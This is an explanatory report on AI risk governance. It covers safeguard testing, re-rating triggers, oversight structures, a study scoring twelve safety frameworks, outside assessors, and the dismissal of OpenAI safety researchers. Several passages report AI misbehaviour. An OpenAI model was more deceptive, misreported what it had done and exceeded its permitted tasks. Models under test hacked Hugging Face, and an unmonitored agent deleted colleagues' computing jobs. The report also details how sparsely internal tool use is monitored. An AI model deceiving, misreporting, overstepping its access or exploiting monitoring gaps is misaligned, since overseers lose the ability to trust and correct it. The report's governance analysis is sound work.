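The developer of the flaw-finding model needs key control indicators for its filter that do not depend on the filter's own records. The most obvious indicator, the number of requests the filter blocks, is zero both when nobody asks for anything dangerous and when the filter is off. The developer can instead compare the number of requests that reach the model with the number the filter checks, and investigate any difference. Each day it can also send a harmless test request through every route to the model, using a request that the filter should block, and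 raise an alarm if one gets an answer.

The list of routes needs checking too. Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk, so accurate figures for the public product would not have revealed the problem. In the invented example, the 85% cut assumes that every criminal group faces the safeguards. If about 6% of the groups had a route around them, the added chance of a large loss would rise from 1 in 1,300 to the limit of 1 in 1,000. A failure of every safeguard for about three weeks would have the same effect, if the risk were spread evenly over the year. An eleven-month gap would leave the model almost as dangerous as it would be without safeguards.

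Any rating that relies on a safeguard should therefore state when someone last confirmed that the safeguard was working, and on which routes. If the safeguard turns out to have been off, the company should correct both the old rating and the current one, as Anthropic did. Otherwise the old rating will mislead anyone who uses past ratings to judge the company's record.

Monitoring has similar limits. Anthropic's monitors check 25% of the potentially consequential actions that common coding agents take inside the company, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the sampling is random and an agent takes ten harmful steps, the chance that monitors check at least one of them is 94% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower. In another incident in the August report, an unmonitored agent deleted many of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic learned of it from the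 deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no record that would confirm this.

### OpenAI's cancelled release and new framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because it did not meet internal standards for safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it had also improved, in that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. The two results may be connected, since a more persistent agent has more opportunities to work around a restriction.

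The decision shows that internal tests can stop a commercially important release, and that OpenAI did not let a gain in persistence make up for a loss in honesty. It is less useful as a precedent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders do not know where the bar was or how far short the model fell, so they cannot tell whether the next model met the same standard.

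OpenAI was already changing its rules after models it was testing hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then suspended some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, cites the July incident and early evidence that an Astra model might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. The same day, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026).

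The 2025 framework needed revision partly because its safeguards for High models applied at deployment, and OpenAI had not deployed the models in the July incident. The incident also put an earlier judgement in doubt. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in February critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown the latter. The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days. This does not prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, because they were different models, but it does show that a company that leaves out a safeguard because a model lacks an ability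 should test for that ability again in every new model.

### When to rate the risk again

A release decision depends on conditions that can change, so the developer should list in advance the events that would reopen the decision. The table gives five such events for the flaw-finding model, using invented figures.

| Trigger | Example | What the developer recalculates |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | A successor raises the added chance of a large loss, before safeguards, to 1 in 50 | The residual risk: an 85% cut now leaves about 1 in 330, which fails |
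| Failed control | A daily test request gets an answer on one route | The residual risk for the whole time the control was off |
| Incident | A hospital finds traces of the model's output in an attacker's tools | Every step in the scenario that the attacker got through |
| Changed baseline | A rival publishes the weights of an equally good model | The marginal risk, which may fall, and the total risk, which may rise |
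| Elapsed time | Three months pass without any of the other triggers | The assumptions, such as how skilled criminals are and how quickly suppliers repair flaws |

Anthropic's policy includes some of these triggers. The company publishes a full report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A failed control does not trigger a separate analysis and generally appears in the next regular report. The filter gap ended in April, and the report describing it came out in August.

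Regular reports can also be out of date when they appear. Anthropic's reports may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report left out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released after the cut-off date.

Time without an accident is a poor reason to lower a rating. Suppose the developer gives equal weight to its three estimates of the chance of a large outage and releases the model with the 85% safeguards. After a year without an outage, the weight on the pessimistic estimate should fall only from 33.3% to 33.2%, because an outage was unlikely under all three. If investigators traced an outage to the model during that year, that weight should rise to about 90%. The developer will learn more from smaller, more frequent events, such as a criminal group getting through the vetting or a supplier taking months to repair a serious flaw.

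It therefore makes sense to raise a rating provisionally on thin evidence, as Anthropic did with misalignment, and to lower it only after someone has confirmed the reason. The drawback is that some alarms will be false, and defenders will lose access while the developer investigates. To shorten that loss of access, the developer can set a deadline for each trigger, such as 14 days, and a default for what happens if the new rating is late. For the flaw-finding model, the default would be to return access to the suppliers and maintainers who had it first. A developer that had published the weights could still recalculate the risk, but it could do little about a bad result except warn the people who run the vulnerable software.

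## Assigning authority and auditing the process

The triggers and deadlines in the developer's release plan will work only if someone has the authority to enforce them. Someone else has to check that they are enforced, and should not report to the people who want the release. Large organisations usually divide these jobs according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020.

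The staff who make and sell a product form the first line, which takes the risks and operates the safeguards. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which sets rules, gives advice and challenges the first line's estimates. Internal auditors form the third line. They check the work of both groups and report to the board, which is accountable to outsiders for the whole arrangement. The table applies the model to the invented developer and to the bank that bought a chatbot.

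| Role | Developer of the flaw-finding model | Bank with a customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Run the risk (first line) | Training, security and product teams, under the executive who owns the release | The customer-service department |
| Challenge it (second line) | A risk team that sets limits, reviews estimates and hires people to attack the safeguards | Risk, compliance and data protection staff, and the people who validate the bank's models |
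| Audit both (third line) | Auditors who check, for example, that staff send the daily test request through every route | Auditors who check that someone retested the chatbot after the seller changed the model |
| Oversee everything | A board committee that can reverse a release | The board's risk committee |

A bank already employs most of the risk staff and auditors it needs because its supervisors expect it to. Its main gap is likely to be knowledge, since an auditor who can test a loan model may not know how to test a chatbot. An AI developer has the knowledge, but nearly all of it is in the teams that build the model, so its risk team may end up relying on the builders' own tests. A small company that cannot afford separate departments can still ensure that nobody approves their own work and hire an outside firm as its auditor.

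In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

### Who owns a dual-use risk and who can stop a release

In its risk register, the developer named the executive who can stop the release as the owner of the misuse risk. That is the right level because the risk depends on training, security, customer vetting and pricing, and no single team controls all of them. The owner should also come from the part of the company that gains from the release. If the head of the risk team owned the risk, product managers could treat safety as someone else's job, and that person would be reviewing their own decisions.

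An executive who gains from a release should not be able to approve it alone. One workable rule requires both the owner and the head of the risk team to agree to a release. Only the board committee can overrule an objection, and it must give its reasons in writing. Emergency stops need a simpler rule. An engineer on night duty who sees the system answer a forbidden test request should be able to cut off access immediately, without fear of punishment for a false alarm.

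A head of risk with a veto over a dual-use model will tend to refuse too often. People will blame that person if criminals use the model to attack a hospital, but hardly anyone will if a hospital stays vulnerable because its engineers could not get the model. The developer can reduce this bias by asking a software maintainer to speak for defenders before each decision, and by requiring written reasons and a review date for refusals as well as approvals.

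### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the authority

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide what to do. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and reverse their decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leaders can also decide without the advisory group's participation. The advisory group therefore cannot stop a release, and the board committee can do so only if it learns of the problem in time.

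In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The report put the change at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied it, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior staff now handle the subjects separately, so the dispute is partly about whether they still make up a team.

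More depends on whether anyone combines the specialists' findings. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and working alone could be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude from their own tests. Jain is in a position to combine the findings, but outsiders do not know whether she does. The arrangement may be older than the news coverage implied. In spring 2025, OpenAI told Obsolete for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that several teams shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group oversaw it, under a chair who served for one year.

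Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's 2025 policy, the officer approved training and release decisions with the chief executive and oversaw compliance with the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belonged to the first or second line of defense. Someone who both approves decisions and oversees compliance will sometimes check their own decisions.

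Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that can elect directors. On 29 April 2026, two days after METR finished its review of the company's February risk report, Anthropic gave the trust new powers. The trust can now request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. These changes make it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer. But a review of a published report comes after the decisions it describes, and Anthropic only needs the trust's approval to go ahead when it relies heavily on marginal risk.

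### What twelve safety frameworks commit companies to do

Stelling and colleagues, who worked with SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. A practice scored 0% if the framework did not mention it, 25% if it was partly described, and 100% if it was exemplary. One or more researchers scored each framework, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

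Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
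| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance. Companies could close much of it by copying one another, because boards, risk officers and auditors have a long history in other industries. In risk analysis even the ceiling is low, which suggests that nobody has good methods to copy yet.

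The governance results match the weaknesses of the three lines in banking:

- Eight companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a job in detail.
- Seven scored 0% for internal audit, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft did best, at 50%, because its framework comes under the company's general internal audit.
- OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. Nine companies scored 10% or less.
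- Nobody scored above 50% for a central team that coordinates all AI risk work. OpenAI scored 0%, more than half a year before the dispute over its preparedness team.

Outside audits were more common, though often narrow. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly yearly third-party reviews, but these covered whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures kept the risk low. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had tested a filter on schedule without checking whether the filter worked.

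All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and none stated its tolerance as both a probability and a severity. xAI came closer than most to defining severity, naming more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but it gave no probability.

Stelling and colleagues also found that two companies had weakened their commitments. xAI's February 2025 draft promised outside testing of its safeguards, but the final version in August said only that xAI "may" give outside testers some documents. The final version also dropped the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, which Grok 4 had exceeded when xAI released it in July. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI research, and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risk with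 competitors'. Neither company clearly explained the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had good reasons or had kept stronger rules internally.

The scores measure documents, so a company with ambitious promises can outscore one that does more to manage risk. A framework can also earn marks for having a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks, such as California's SB 53, may push companies to promise less to limit their legal risk, and their lower scores would then look like a decline in safety.

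Stelling and colleagues also had ties to their subject. They took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that link and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

Finally, the results are out of date for some companies. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its framework. The study is still useful as a list of things to look for, but not as a current ranking of the companies.

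### Access, payment and the right to publish

A company can hire an outside reviewer to do what its own auditors cannot, but the reviewer's independence depends on the terms of the review. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let METR investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

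In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and in October it announced the terms of an arrangement with METR that includes office space and internal tools. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms that limit or protect the work |
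|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to; Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that look inside the model | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish findings |
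| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that reviewers discover their blind spots by interviewing employees, and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it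 expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Assessors still have considerable access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but insists that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. The main weakness is that OpenAI approves the sources, because a company can then steer an honest reviewer away from a problem without changing the report.

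Payment can distort a review even when the reviewers have good access. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing both if it angered Enron's managers. After Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for appointing and paying a listed company's auditor, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. OpenAI's terms for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. An AI developer could go further and have its board committee, or a body like Anthropic's trust, hire the reviewers and set their fees. Goodfire's role needs particular care because its researchers will help OpenAI correct its models as well as report on them.

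A reviewer who finds a serious problem also needs to be able to publish it. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside reports. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is better, since the company may redact information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors also allow time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when criminals could bypass a safeguard, but without a deadline, such as the 90 days usual for software flaws, OpenAI could hold back a report indefinitely.

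### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after a leak inquiry. In September a news site had reported on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and security staff suspected the three of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, reports that investigators examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal.

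The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, said managers told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Balesni said he had authorisation to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and had first removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three had raised safety concerns, and Korbak believes he lost his job for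 doing so.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a breach beyond what the three had described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

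The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages destroy the record that could have cleared the researchers. Korbak replies that such messages are ordinary security practice. But OpenAI investigated and judged the matter itself and did not specify what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot check its findings. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

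Whatever the reason, the dismissals can weaken outside review. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Anthropic and OpenAI have also chosen opposite defaults. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model design. OpenAI lists the employees who may speak to Apollo, and the rest have to go through the company. Under Anthropic's rule, employees can check in advance whether a conversation is allowed, which protects both them and the company's secrets. A developer could add a recorded channel for these conversations and have a board committee review any plan to dismiss someone who works with outside assessors.

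### Whether the process changes any decisions

The strongest criticism of this process is that it can legitimise decisions a company has already made. On this view, executives choose the release date, staff write the safety argument to fit it, a committee with no power to block the release reviews the argument, and a published report makes the result look rigorous. Some evidence fits this description. Leaders keep the final say, and most frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development. xAI's final framework lacked thresholds that its newest model had already exceeded. METR found serious faults in Anthropic's argument about automated research, but by then Anthropic had been using the model for weeks.

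Defenders reply that written commitments make it visible when a company weakens them. Because the old versions were still available, Stelling and colleagues could show that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their promises. Anthropic publishes a dated log of its changes, with marked-up copies of most of the recent versions. In 2024 it reported its own lapses, including a set of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

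Public commitments let outsiders see when a company retreats from them, but do not prevent the retreat. After the late tests, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the extra time would avoid rushed work. That may well be right, and because the explanation is public, anyone can dispute it. A company that publishes nothing avoids this scrutiny. Public commitments therefore help most when someone can act on them, such as a regulator, a court, a large customer or an employee who refuses to sign.

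An outsider can check whether a risk team is a rubber stamp by looking at its past decisions. Suppose a careful team would object to one release in ten. It would approve ten in a row 35% of the time, so a short run of approvals is weak evidence of a rubber stamp. It would approve 40 in a row only about 1.5% of the time, so a company with that record should be able to show releases that it delayed or changed before the final vote. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of this kind.

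### A checklist for judging a programme

Customers, investors, journalists and regulators can use these questions. Some of the documents contain secrets, but a company can let a reviewer read them on its premises.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does one person own each severe risk? | The register entry, and an interview with the owner | The owner needs someone else's permission to stop the product |
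| Can anyone outside the product team stop a release? | The written rule, and the record of the last objection | Nobody can remember an objection |
| Did the company set its limits before it saw the results? | Dated versions of the limits and the test reports | A limit changed shortly before a release |
| Do the safeguards work on every route? | The list of routes, with the date and result of each last test | The only figures come from the safeguards' own logs |
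| Do internal auditors check results as well as paperwork? | The latest audit report and the list of overdue repairs | The auditors report to the executive who owns the risk |
| Could outside reviewers see what they needed? | The contract, and a list of refused requests for documents or interviews | The company chose every person they spoke to |
| Who hired and paid the reviewers? | The fee, who approved it, and any other work for the company | The reviewers also sell services to the team they review |
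| Could the reviewers publish bad news? | The publication clause and a log of redactions with reasons | The company can delay a report without a deadline |
| Can employees raise concerns safely? | The policy against retaliation, and the number and outcome of past reports | Staff do not know what they may tell a reviewer |
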